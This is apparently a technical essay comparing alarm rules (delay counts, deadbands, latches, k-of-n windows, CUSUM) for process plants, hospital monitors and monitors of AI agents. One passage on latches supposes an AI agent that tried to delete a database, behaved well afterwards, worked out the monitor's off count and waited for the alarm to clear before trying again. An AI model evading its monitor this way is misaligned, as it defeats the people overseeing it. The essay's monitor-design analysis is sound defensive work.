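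In the twenty-action trace from the first section, with n = m = 1, the run lengths between the six alarms are 3, 3, 2, 5 and 4 actions. At one action a second, the index is 0.32, above the cutoff of 0.05. At one action every 30 seconds, it is 0.011, below the cutoff, although the alarms occur at the same actions. Designers of AI monitors therefore need a cutoff that reflects how long a person takes to look at an alarm and respond, rather than borrowing 0.05.

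Wang and Chen found faults in the index even for process plants. Because the index is an average, run lengths of 20 and 21 seconds give 0.0488 and pass, while two of 20 seconds fail. It doesn't detect a very brief alarm followed by a long quiet spell, because the run length is long. It also can't identify which alarms in a recording are flapping. Wang and Chen replaced it with two rules. Under the first, an alarm is flapping if either its duration or the gap before the next alarm is less than 20 seconds. Under the second, it is flapping if its durations or gaps stay nearly constant, because an oscillating process repeats itself, while an operator's responses would vary.

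### Removing flapping while the plant runs

Wang and Chen's remedy is a delay timer with the same count in both directions, which adjusts itself every hour:

1. The on and off counts both start at 20, with one reading per second.
2. After an hour, the method applies this timer to the hour's raw alarm signal and lists how long the remaining alarms lasted.
3. If these durations are irregular, the count stays at 20. If they are regular, the method attributes them to oscillation and sets a new count.
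4. The timer then filters live readings with the current count.

The new count is

$$m = \min\left(m_U,\; \bar{T} + \frac{S}{\sqrt{2R}}\right)$$

where $\bar{T}$ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the durations, R is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and $m_U$ is the largest count that the permitted delay allows. If the remaining alarms last 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and R is 5%, the new count is about 36. If the alarm is on most of the time, the method uses the gaps between alarms instead of their durations.

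Wang and Chen ran their test on recordings from a large thermal power station in Shandong, China. One alarm watched the spread between 54 temperature sensors on a generator and sounded 1,117 times in 24 hours. All of these alarms lasted less than 6 seconds, so a count of 20 removes them. Wang and Chen point out that a count of 6 would too, with less delay. By the run-length formula, a monitor with d = 0.9 takes 72 seconds on average to reach 20 flags in a row and 9 seconds to reach 6.

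The second alarm monitored the water level in a heater and sounded 244 times in 24 hours. Operators responded to none of these alarms, which had been recurring for more than six months, since the plant started up. The level was above the limit for most of the day but kept dipping below it. 
In 101 cases the dip lasted less than 20 seconds, so an off count of 20 would keep the alarm on through those dips but still leave about 143 alarms. The longer dips came from the oscillation, which is why the method needs to adjust its count.

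Brief alarms with long gaps between them, like those from the temperature sensors, need a higher on count, while long alarms with brief gaps, like those from the water level, need a higher off count. Raising both counts together works in either case, but it delays detection unnecessarily for the water level. An off count can only merge 244 unanswered alarms into a few long ones, so somebody still has to find out why the level oscillates, or whether the limit is in the right place.

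### Recommended delays and deadbands

Naghoosi lists the starting values from ISA and from EEMUA, a British-based association of engineering equipment users. The delay applies to turning the alarm on or off.

| Type of measurement | Deadband | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

Naghoosi cautions that a single rule for deadbands doesn't always give the best result, because measurements of the same type can differ in structure and noise. The percentages are also ambiguous, since engineers may apply them either to the instrument's range or to the alarm limit. For a thermometer that covers 200 degrees and has its limit at 50 degrees, a 1% deadband is 2 degrees if it is based on the range and half a degree if it is based on the limit.

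Used as on counts, these delays suit only monitors that almost never miss. With one check per second and d = 0.9, the mean wait is 39 seconds for 15 flags in a row and more than an hour and a half for 60. With an off count of 60 and p = 0.05, the alarm would take about seven minutes to clear.

Recorded alarms are a better guide for setting the off count than the type of sensor. In *On the use of delay timers and latches for efficient alarm design*, Kondaveeti, Izadi and colleagues (2011) choose the lengths of on-delays and off-delays from a plant's history of alarms and returns to normal. The off count has to bridge the gaps between a return to normal and the next alarm in the same episode, so those are the relevant gaps to measure in such a history.

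### The cost of a long off count

False flags reset the off counter, so the alarm often outlasts the hazard by more than m cycles. At a false-flag rate of p = 0.05, an alarm takes 5.8 cycles on average to clear with an off count of m = 5, and 36 cycles with m = 20. In the twenty-action trace, an off count of 3 instead of 2 would have kept the alarm on past the end of the trace, because a false flag at action 19 restarts the count.

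An alarm that is still on can hide a second hazard. Suppose m = 20 and p = 0.05, and a new hazard begins 20 cycles after the first one ends. The alarm clears in time only if the monitor flags none of those 20 cycles, which has a 36% chance of happening. In the other 64% of cases, the second hazard produces no new alarm, and a person who has already dealt with the first problem has no reason to look again. The danger is greatest in systems that respond only when the alarm changes from off to on, as one of the AI-agent monitors in a later section does. Separate alarms for different kinds of hazard reduce the problem, as does a repeat notification when flags resume after a period without any.

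Long alarms may also add to alarm fatigue. ISA's definition of a nuisance alarm includes one that stays on after the operator has taken the correct action, and a long off count creates such alarms. In *Univariate model-based deadband alarm design for nonlinear processes*, Tulsyan and Gopaluni blame disasters such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery partly on poor alarm design and complacent operators. They are concerned with the number of alarms, which a longer off count reduces, so it is only a guess that lingering alarms do similar harm.

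### Deadbands

A deadband serves much the same purpose as an off count. Tulsyan and Gopaluni describe deadbands as far more common in industry than delay timers, and Naghoosi says they are popular because modern control systems have them built in.

Let $p_1$ be the probability that a healthy reading is above the alarm limit, and $p_2$ the probability that it is below the lower, clearing limit. In Naghoosi's two-state Markov model, the share of healthy time spent in false alarm is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Widening the deadband lowers $p_2$ without changing $p_1$, so that share rises.

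For example, suppose healthy readings follow a bell curve and exceed the limit 5% of the time, while faulty readings have the same spread and exceed it 90% of the time. If the alarm clears only when the reading is a full standard deviation below the limit, the alarm is off for about 1.2% of a fault instead of 10%. The number of separate alarms in 1,000 faulty readings falls from 90 to 11. False alarms take up 6.3% of healthy time instead of 5%, but start about as often as before. Like the off count, this rule helps almost entirely during the fault.

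Tulsyan and Gopaluni extend the calculation to processes whose behaviour changes over time. They update the false alarm rate F at each reading:

$$F_t = P(\text{above the limit}) + P(\text{in the deadband}) \times F_{t-1}$$

If the probabilities stay constant, this converges to Naghoosi's formula. They present the method as a way to avoid assuming that readings are independent, but multiplying the last two terms is exact only if the current reading doesn't depend on the alarm's previous state. A slowly drifting signal violates that condition, because a reading in the deadband is more likely just after a reading above the limit.

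*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) applies deadbands to a health score for AI agents. The score runs from 0 to 100, updates every 60 seconds by default, and combines 20 signals, such as response delays and the agent's use of its context window. An agent moves from "watch" to "alert" when its score falls below 70, and returns to "watch" only at 73 or above. Likewise, it leaves "safe" at 85 and returns at 88. With successive scores of 72, 69, 71, 72 and 73, the agent enters "alert" at the second score and leaves it at the fifth. With a single limit of 70, the alert would have cleared at the third.

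Whether three points are enough depends on how much a healthy agent's score varies from minute to minute. Liu also says that escalation happens only after several consecutive cycles confirm the decline, but the transition rules as written contain only scores, so a single score of 69 is enough to raise the alert.

### Latches

A *latch* keeps an alarm or a protective action on until someone resets it, however many clean cycles follow, so the off count is effectively infinite. In Liu's framework, a score below 50 starts a controlled shutdown, and recovery requires manual confirmation. Over 15 days of use the scores ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, so the score itself never triggered this shutdown, and the deployment did not test manual recovery from a low score.

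The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* uses both methods. Its 22 alarms have deadbands and clear by themselves, while its 11 interlocks, which override the controls to protect the plant, are latched. An interlock resets only if the measured variable is back inside a safer limit and the operator or agent then requests a reset. For example, one interlock stops the heating when the reactor temperature reaches 348 K, and it can be reset only below 345 K. The reset limits are about 5% inside the trip limits for levels and pressures, and about 0.9% inside for temperature.

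The plant's alarms also have a state for a condition that returned to normal before anyone acknowledged it. This state keeps a brief hazard visible to the operator without indicating that it is still going on, which the off count does badly.

*OperAItor* offers little evidence on how wide the reset margins should be. The interlocks read the true state of the simulated plant rather than its noisy sensors, so noise can't make them switch on and off repeatedly. Six of the eleven also stop the plant and end the trial, so nobody resets them. The benchmark was designed to compare ways of checking an AI agent's proposed actions, and its designers warn against using the limits in a real plant.

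A latch is the safer choice when clean readings are weak evidence that the danger has passed. An AI agent that tried to delete a database may behave well for the next five actions and then try again. If the agent can work out the off count, it can wait for the alarm to clear before it does. But a person has to reset a latched alarm after every false alarm. A monitor that checks once a minute with p = 0.05 would need a reset about every 20 minutes with an on count of 1, and about every six days with an on count of 3. A latch is therefore practical only if the on count or the monitor keeps false alarms rare.

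### Should the off count be shorter than the on count?

The on count protects against false flags and the off count against misses, so there is no general reason for them to be equal. A shorter off count makes sense if misses are rare, or if an alarm that lingers does more harm than one that clears too soon. A shorter off count does not make premature clearing less likely, although one recent paper gives that as its reason for choosing one.

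*Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (Pearce, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents an alert system for people living near a British landfill that emits hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs. Every 15 minutes, the system's models use the weather to estimate whether hydrogen sulphide and methane concentrations are high at each of two sites. Each of the four resulting signals has an on count of 3 (45 minutes) and an off count of 2 (30 minutes).

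They correctly explain that the longer on count suppresses brief spikes, but they are wrong that the shorter off count prevents the system from declaring an episode over during a brief lull in the wind that carries the gas. A shorter off count makes this more likely. Any run of three unflagged checks contains a run of two, so an off count of 2 clears the alarm whenever an off count of 3 would, and also during lulls of exactly two checks. This holds whether or not the checks are independent.

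Raising the off count from 2 to 3 could make an alarm take much longer to clear by mistake. Pearce and colleagues' benchmark classifier catches between 58% and 75% of high readings, depending on the season, and they report that their own model matches it. With a hit rate of 0.7 and independent misses, an alarm would clear by mistake after an average of 3.6 hours with an off count of 2, and 13 hours with an off count of 3.

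Pearce and colleagues give a better argument for an off count of 2 elsewhere in the paper. The World Health Organization's odour guideline uses 30-minute averages, and an off count of 2 prevents the alarm from clearing within one such period. That is a good reason to choose 2 over 1, but not over 3. They also call the asymmetry cautious, because the system is slow to escalate and quick to signal that an episode may be over. For the landfill's neighbours, caution would more naturally mean raising the alarm early and clearing it late.

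Pearce and colleagues chose the two counts by searching many combinations of settings for the one whose alert levels best matched those calculated from the gas sensors, and explained the choice afterwards. The paper describes these explanations as interpretations rather than derivations. The search could not show which off count serves residents best, because they applied the same two counts to the sensor readings. If an off count of 2 ends an alert too early, it can end the sensor-based alert early as well, and the two alerts still agree. Residents' odour reports are an independent check on the alerts, but they are daily totals, too coarse to distinguish a 30-minute clearance from a 45-minute one.

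## Do other rules detect hazards sooner for the same number of false alarms?

Several do, especially when the monitor often misses hazards. With a false-flag rate of 0.05 and a hit rate of 0.6, an on count of 3 gives a false alarm every 8,420 cycles and detects a hazard after 9.1 cycles, on average. A rule that needs four flags in any six cycles gives less than half as many false alarms and detects a hazard after 8.0 cycles. CUSUM, which uses a running sum, takes 7.4 cycles and also gives fewer false alarms than the on count. But when the hit rate is 0.9, the on count is the fastest of the three.

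An on count discards the flags in any run that a miss cuts short. During those 9.1 cycles, the monitor raises 5.4 flags on average, although the rule needs only three in a row. The rules below keep some of that evidence. Like the run-length formula, the calculations assume independent verdicts unless otherwise noted.

### Counting flags in a window

A *k-of-n rule* raises the alarm when the monitor has flagged at least k of the last n cycles. An on count of n is the special case k = n. Codex's limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews is a k-of-n rule, and factories have used such rules since at least 1956. Adnan describes a set of rules from the Western Electric Company. One applies when two of three successive readings are more than two standard deviations from the mean, and another when four of five are more than one standard deviation from it. Adnan, Cheng and colleagues (2012) proposed k-of-n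 rules for alarms in process plants in *A generalized delay-timer for alarm triggering*.

A small Markov chain gives the mean wait for a 3-of-4 rule. While the alarm is off, only the last three verdicts matter, because the next verdict completes the window of four. In this table, 1 is a flag, 0 is an unflagged cycle, and the newest verdict is on the right.

| Last three verdicts | If the next cycle is flagged | If it is unflagged |
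|---|---|---|
| 000 or 100 (start) | 001 | start |
| 001 | 011 | 010 |
| 010 | 101 | start |
| 011 | alarm | 110 |
| 101 | alarm | 010 |
| 110 | alarm | start |

The verdicts 100 and 000 share a state because the old flag leaves the window too soon to contribute to an alarm. Each row gives one equation for the mean wait from that state. For example:

$$E_{\text{start}} = 1 + pE_{001} + (1-p)E_{\text{start}} \qquad\qquad E_{011} = 1 + (1-p)E_{110}$$

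Solving all six equations with p = 0.05 gives the 3-of-4 rule a mean wait of 3,005 cycles before a false alarm. Replacing p with d = 0.6 gives a detection delay of 6.3 cycles. Both figures fall between those for two in a row (420 and 4.4 cycles) and three in a row (8,420 and 9.1 cycles). The 3-of-4 rule detects hazards sooner than three in a row but raises nearly three times as many false alarms.

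If the budget is one false alarm per 8,420 cycles, a 4-of-6 rule meets it easily, with a mean wait of about 19,160 cycles for a false alarm. It also detects hazards sooner than three in a row, with a delay of 8.0 cycles. At p = 0.05, requiring a fourth flag makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. Allowing up to two unflagged cycles among the four flags loses only part of that gain, because after the first flag there are only ten ways for the other three to fall within the next five cycles.

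The advantage can disappear for short hazards. For a hazard that lasts five cycles with d = 0.6, three in a row misses 61% of the time, 3-of-4 misses 42% and 4-of-6 misses 66%. At d = 0.9, the miss rates are 12.5%, 3% and 8%. If an agent can do its damage by the third action, a rule that needs four flags can't raise the alarm in time unless the window already contains false flags.

Earlier false flags that are still in the window can also, by luck, make a rule detect a hazard sooner. In the twenty-action trace from the first section, a 3-of-4 rule would have raised the alarm at action 8, the first hazardous action, because the window still included the false flags at actions 5 and 6. The on count of 3 raised it at action 12.

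A designer also has to decide what to do with the verdicts in the window when an alarm clears. Suppose the verdicts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, with a 3-of-4 rule and an off count of 1. The alarm turns on at the fourth cycle and off at the fifth. At the sixth, three of the last four cycles are flagged, so the alarm would turn on again if the old verdicts still counted. Adnan empties the window whenever the alarm clears, so here it stays off.

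Adnan also compared the rules on one recording of a flow reading from an oil-sands plant, which contained one fault. At an alarm limit of 33.82, 3-of-5 was in false alarm for 4.65% of healthy time and detected the fault after 4 samples, while five in a row was in false alarm for 1.23% and took 6 samples. Those false alarm rates are not equal, but raising the limit for 3-of-5 to 34.84 cut its rate to 0.1%, and it still detected the fault after 5 samples. However, its alarm was then off for 57% of the fault, compared with 24% for five in a row at the lower limit. These rules had an off count of 1, and a longer one would have reduced the time the alarm was off during the fault.

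### Formulas for k-of-n rules and the 2019 correction

The number of states grows quickly with the window, which makes general formulas hard to find. Adnan gives an exact formula for rules that need two flags. With an off count of 1 and q = 1 − p, the share of healthy time in false alarm is

$$\frac{p\left(1-q^{n-1}\right)}{p\left(1-q^{n-1}\right)+q\left(2-q^{n-1}\right)}$$

At p = 0.05, this is 0.25% for two in a row and 0.47% for 2-of-3. For other rules, Adnan's algorithm lists every possible window as a state, removes the states that never recur and merges those that behave alike. For an alarm that turns on by a 3-of-4 rule and off by a 2-of-3 rule, it reduces the number of states from 16 to 9.

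Adnan conjectures that the number of alarm-off states for a k-of-n rule is the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from n. That gives 6 states for 3-of-4 and 20 for 4-of-6, but about 2.5 billion for a rule like Codex's 10 in 50. Simulation is more practical for a rule that large.

Zeng, Tan and Zhou (2017) published explicit formulas for the general case in *Performance assessment for generalized delay-timers in alarm configuration*. In a comment on that paper, Heidari and Izadi (2019) reported an error in the calculation of both the false alarm rate and the missed alarm rate. Designers should not use the 2017 formulas for those two rates without the correction. They can instead solve the chain for their own rule, as above, or simulate it.

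### Averaging the score

Converting a numeric score into a yes-or-no flag discards information. Suppose a monitor scores actions from 0 to 100 and flags those at 80 or above. Three scores of 79 produce no flags, while three scores of 81 satisfy an on count of 3. A score of 81 also counts the same as a score of 100.

A *moving average* keeps some of this information by comparing the mean of the last few scores with the alarm limit. Adnan simulated 2,000 readings, one per second, with a mean of 0 and variance of 1 in healthy operation, and a mean of 3 and variance of 4 during a fault. With a limit of 1.7, the raw readings gave 39 false alarms and 263 missed alarms, counting each reading separately. Averaging the last eight readings reduced false alarms to 0 and missed alarms to 31, but delayed the alarm by 6 seconds.

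Much of that delay came from keeping the limit at 1.7. Averages vary less than single readings, so the designer can lower the limit without causing many false alarms. When Adnan set the limit so that the false and missed alarm rates were equal, averaging three readings gave rates of 4.2% and a mean delay of 1.65 seconds. Averaging eight gave 0.3% and 3.1 seconds, again counting an immediate alarm as zero.

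Consecutive averages are correlated even when the readings are independent. Two neighbouring eight-reading averages have seven readings in common, so if one is above the limit, the next probably is too. An on count applied to an average therefore removes far fewer false alarms than the run-length formula predicts. For the same reason, Adnan could not find a simple formula for the average's detection delay and had to calculate it numerically.

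The *exponentially weighted moving average* has no fixed window. It combines each new score, x, with the previous average:

$$Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}$$

Older scores lose weight gradually, and the software needs to store only one number. The rule also works with flags if a flag counts as 1 and an unflagged cycle as 0. With λ = 0.3, three flags in a row raise the average from 0 to 0.66, and an unflagged cycle then lowers it only to 0.46. For independent scores, the average is about as steady as a moving average of (2 − λ)/λ readings, or 5.7 at λ = 0.3.

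### Counters that go down instead of resetting

Another approach keeps the counter but takes less off the count after an unflagged cycle. Taheri-Kalani, Latif-Shabgahi and Alyari Shooredeli (2018), in *On the use of penalty approach for design and analysis*, replace the reset with a "penalty" and report lower false alarm rates, lower missed alarm rates and shorter delays in certain cases. Softening the reset only for the counter that turns the alarm on can only make alarms start sooner, including false ones, so any reduction in false alarms must come from the rule for clearing the alarm or from a different alarm limit.

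*Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) uses a "suspicion counter" on the data link between aircraft instruments. The counter rises when a transmitted word looks suspicious, falls when one doesn't, and never goes below zero. The link carries 610 words a second, or about 22 million in a ten-hour flight. According to the paper's Markov model, a threshold of 50 leaves almost no chance of a false alarm during the flight, even if 40% of legitimate words are wrongly flagged.

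If each verdict moves such a counter by one, the mean wait for a false alarm is 9.6 billion words, or about 435 flights. At a hit rate of 0.6, the counter reaches 50 after an average of 240 words, or 0.4 seconds. An on count of 18 would take 40 seconds to detect the hazard and give roughly one false alarm per flight. A poor monitor that checks very often therefore gains far more from a better rule than a good monitor does.

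### CUSUM

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, sets the size of each step according to how strongly the verdict points to a hazard. The measure is the *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable the verdict is during a hazard than without one. At p = 0.05 and d = 0.6:

- A flag is 12 times as probable during a hazard, so it adds ln(0.6/0.05) = 2.48.
- An unflagged cycle is less than half as probable during a hazard, so it adds ln(0.4/0.95) = −0.86.

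The sum starts at zero. At each cycle, the rule adds the value for the new verdict, replaces any negative total with zero, and raises the alarm if the total has reached a threshold h:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{hazard})}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{no hazard})}\right)$$

A flag followed by an unflagged cycle leaves 1.62, where the run counter returns to zero. Over six cycles, the difference grows:

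| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run counter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CUSUM | 2.48 | 1.62 | 4.10 | 6.59 | 5.72 | 8.21 |
| Rounded sum | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The last row uses rounded values, with a flag adding 3 and an unflagged cycle subtracting 1, which keeps nearly the same ratio. With an alarm threshold of 10, this version would raise the alarm at cycle 6. It raises the alarm whenever a 4-of-6 rule would, and also raises it for slower patterns, such as five flags in ten cycles.

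Without the floor at zero, the rule would be slow to detect a hazard after a quiet period. On average, the unrounded sum falls by 0.70 per quiet cycle and rises by 1.14 per hazardous one. After 100 quiet cycles it would be near −70, and a hazard would have to last about 61 cycles to bring it back to zero.

*Real-Time Misbehavior Detection in IEEE 802.11e Based WLANs* (2014) uses a similar sum, again with a floor at zero. Each flagged cycle adds 1 − s, and each unflagged cycle subtracts s. The sum tends to rise when the monitor flags more than a fraction s of cycles and to fall when it flags fewer, so s has to lie between the false-flag rate and the hit rate. If s is 0.26, this sum matches the CUSUM above except for its scale.

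For the rounded sum, a Markov chain with one state for each value from 0 to 9 gives a mean wait of about 14,930 cycles before a false alarm and a delay of 7.4 cycles. Lowering the threshold to 9 would shorten the delay to 6.4 cycles, but false alarms would come every 5,140 cycles, exceeding the limit of one every 8,420.

A sum of numeric scores can take any value, so its states can't be listed individually. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), on faults and attacks in systems that combine computers with physical equipment, approximates the sum by dividing its range into a finite number of states. The designer first chooses the amount to subtract at each step, then the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate.

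Using scores directly can shorten the delay further. Suppose healthy and hazardous scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the flag limit gives p = 0.05 and d = 0.6. A CUSUM of the scores would then rise by an average of 1.80 per hazardous cycle, compared with 1.14 for a CUSUM of the flags. With high thresholds, the CUSUM of the flags would take over 50% more cycles to trigger the alarm.

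### In what sense is CUSUM optimal?

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), a paper on quality control. Page compared inspection rules by average run length, the mean number of samples taken before a rule triggers action, but did not prove that CUSUM was the best possible rule.

Gary Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) compared rules with at least a given mean wait for a false alarm by their mean detection delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable starting time and earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a hazard that begins when the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit, as the required mean wait for a false alarm grows without bound. George Moustakides's *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for finite waits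 too.

Both proofs assume that readings are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the hazard continues until the alarm. Because of the last assumption, the proofs don't show that CUSUM misses the fewest short hazards. At d = 0.6, the rounded sum misses 66% of five-cycle hazards, the same share as 4-of-6. With yes-or-no flags, the exact result applies only to false-alarm waits that some threshold can produce, unless the rule sometimes decides at random.

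### Comparing the rules

This table gives mean waits in cycles. The rounded sum uses the same steps and threshold in every column, although they were chosen for p = 0.05 and d = 0.6.

| Rule | False alarm, p = 0.05 | False alarm, p = 0.10 | Delay, d = 0.9 | Delay, d = 0.6 | Delay, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 420 | 110 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 3,005 | 425 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
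| 3 in a row | 8,420 | 1,110 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 24.4 |
| 4 of 6 | 19,160 | 1,450 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 19.1 |
| Rounded sum, threshold 10 | 14,930 | 950 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 14.4 |

At d = 0.9, the three-in-a-row rule is the fastest of the three rules that meet the budget at p = 0.05, because it needs only three flags and a good monitor usually raises them in consecutive cycles. At d = 0.6 it is the slowest of the three, and at d = 0.4 it takes ten cycles longer than the rounded sum.

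### Reasons to keep a simple count

A designer can choose an on count n without modeling the hazard, using only the false-flag rate and the false-alarm budget, which both concern harmless work. CUSUM also requires a hit rate, and therefore examples of hazards, which may be rare or unlike the next one. A k-of-n rule can meet its budget without a hit rate, but choosing the fastest such rule requires an estimate of that rate.

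A count is also easy to audit, because anyone can see three refusals in a row in a log. To explain a total of 8.21, a reviewer needs the values that produced it. The rounded sum is a reasonable compromise, since a reviewer can check it by adding threes and subtracting ones.

A third argument for simple counts, that they tolerate a misjudged hit rate, is only partly true. An on count is set without using the hit rate, so misjudging the rate can't make the setting wrong. But the hit rate still affects the delay, and more than it does under the other rules. If the real rate is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the delay grows by 15 cycles for three in a row and by 7 for the rounded sum.

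With a threshold of 9, the rounded sum never detects a hazard later than three in a row does, whatever the hit rate, because three consecutive flags always add 9. That guarantee comes with more false alarms.

The on count seems to tolerate a misjudged false-flag rate better than the other rules. If the false-flag rate p is 0.10 instead of 0.05, false alarms become nearly 8 times as frequent for three in a row, 13 times for 4-of-6 and 16 times for the rounded sum. The last two usually need at least four false flags close together, and the probability of that grows faster with p than the probability of three in a row. Adnan found a related pattern when moving the alarm limit, which changes p. Five in a row was the most sensitive to this change and 3-of-5 the least, though 3-of-5 and three in a row behaved much alike. Adnan concluded that the number of flags required affects sensitivity more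 than the length of the window does.

Clustered false flags can matter more than the choice of rule. In the clustered monitor from the earlier section, where 70% of false flags are followed by another, runs of at least four flags occur about every 194 cycles. Each run satisfies 4-of-6 and takes the rounded sum past 10, so both rules raise false alarms at least about that often. The three-in-a-row rule raises one about every 136 cycles. CUSUM could allow for clustering by giving less weight to a flag that follows another, but the designer would then have to measure how verdicts depend on each other, both in harmless work and during hazards.

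## What have hospital studies found about delaying alarms?

Delaying alarms by 10 to 20 seconds can remove roughly half of them on some hospital bedside monitors, because many abnormal readings return to normal within that time. Most of the evidence comes from replay, in which researchers apply a new setting to recorded readings and count the alarms that would have sounded. There is much less evidence on whether nurses then respond faster, or on how often a delay keeps help from a patient who needs it.

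A bedside delay is an on count measured in seconds. Most of the studies concern the pulse oximeter, a device usually clipped to a finger. It estimates *oxygen saturation*, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Hospital patients average about 95%, and many monitors sound an alarm at 90%. Readings drop when a patient briefly breathes too little, but also when the patient moves or the clip slips.

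### How many alarms sound, and how many need action?

Intensive care monitors can produce hundreds of alarms per patient per day. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a 12-day analysis at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day. In one intensive care unit the average was 771, or about one every two minutes. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, reports 147,027 alarms in two weeks from two neuroscience units in San Francisco. Based on the average number of patients in each unit, that is roughly 530 alarms per patient per day in one and 410 in the other.

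Few of these alarms lead to any treatment. Siebig, Kuhls and Imhoff (2010), in *Intensive care unit alarms*, found that 15% of cardiovascular alarms in intensive care were clinically relevant. Fernandes and colleagues also describe a study by Lawless of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Of these, 5.5% led to a change in treatment, 68% were false, and staff set off the rest by handling the patient or the equipment. A review by Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring*, reports that 5% to 13% of intensive care alarms need action. Another review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

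An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. The patient's oxygen may have fallen and then recovered, or it may be permanently low because of a lung disease that the nurses already know about. A delay can remove the alarm for a brief dip, whether the dip is real or caused by a loose sensor, but not the alarm for a reading that stays low all day.

### Do frequent alarms slow nurses down?

The Maryland Office of Health Care Quality (2006), a state hospital regulator, described a patient who stopped breathing while being weaned off a ventilator. The oxygen alarm sounded, but nobody acted on it because many other alarms were sounding in the unit. In another case, two patients' pulse oximeters sounded at once. A nurse went promptly to the first patient, but the response to the second was delayed, and that patient died.

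Cases like these show that patients can die when alarms go unanswered, but not how much each extra alarm slows the response. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) cites a study that linked exposure to needless alarms with slower responses. That link doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delay, because very sick patients set off more alarms and also keep their nurses busier. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers haven't established how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it.

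Nurses may also base how often they respond to alarms on how reliable they think the alarms are. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Tanner in which nurses who believed that 10% of alarms were true responded to about 10% of them. Suppose 100 alarms include 10 true ones, and a delay removes 50 of the false ones. If nurses still believe that 10% are true and choose which alarms to answer at random, they would answer 5 of the remaining 50, including one true alarm on average, the same as before the delay. If they learn that 20% are now true and respond to 20%, they would answer two true alarms on average.

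MDedge (2017) reported on a programme to reduce intensive care alarms at Harlem Hospital Center in New York. Afua Kunadu, a physician there, said that it "may take years to recondition clinicians" to treat alarms as something they must answer.

Nurses' responses to alarms can improve without any change to the alarms. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, researchers observed two groups of intensive care nurses using the same checklist for good alarm practice, and gave one group an additional reminder tool. Response times fell by about 15% to 23% in that group and did not improve in the other. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a four-hour workshop for nurses in Iran. Researchers observed 60 nurses for 100 hours before the workshop and 100 hours after, and the share of effective responses rose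 from 38.9% to 46.9%. The before-and-after comparison makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the workshop. Neither study tested a delay, but both suggest that if a hospital changes its alarm settings and trains its staff at the same time, it can't credit the settings with all of the improvement.

### How many alarms does a short delay remove?

The most detailed bedside observations come from a 12-bed medical intensive care unit in Utah. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow first published the study in 2009, and it also appears in Görges's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on ventilators, recording each alarm, who came in and what they did. There were 1,214 alarms, about six an hour, with a median length of 17 seconds.

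The researchers sorted the alarms by the response of the staff:

- 23% were *effective*, meaning that a qualified person took action related to the alarm no later than five minutes after it ended.
- 41% were *ignored*, usually because a qualified person was in the room but took no such action.
- 36% were *ineffective*, because no qualified person was there or came in response.

A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. These alarms were classified without regard to whether the reading was correct, though later accounts sometimes call them false. For example, if a patient's oxygen fell for 18 seconds while the nurse was next door, the alarm counts as ineffective even though the fall was real. Fernandes and colleagues report that delays cut "false alarms" by 25% to 67% in several studies, and the upper figure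 may well be the 19-second result.

The delay could also have removed some alarms that staff acted on. About 548 of the 1,214 alarms ended within 15 seconds, and at least 479 of those were ignored or ineffective. That leaves up to 69 short alarms that led to action, out of about 280 effective ones. Some of these may have ended quickly because a nurse fixed the problem, in which case a delay would have silenced a useful alarm.

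More than half of the effective alarms came from infusion and feeding pumps, which deliver drugs and liquid food. These alarms stopped only when somebody attended to the pump, so a 19-second delay would have postponed them without removing any. The delay can remove other alarms because about a third of all alarms in the study ended with nobody in the room.

Görges also proposed suppressing ventilator alarms during tasks such as washing the patient or clearing the airway. Combined with the 19-second delay, this would have reduced the ignored and ineffective alarms from 934 to 274. By the percentages above, the delay alone would have left about 307, so it accounts for nearly all of the reduction. However, knowing what the staff are doing might allow a shorter delay.

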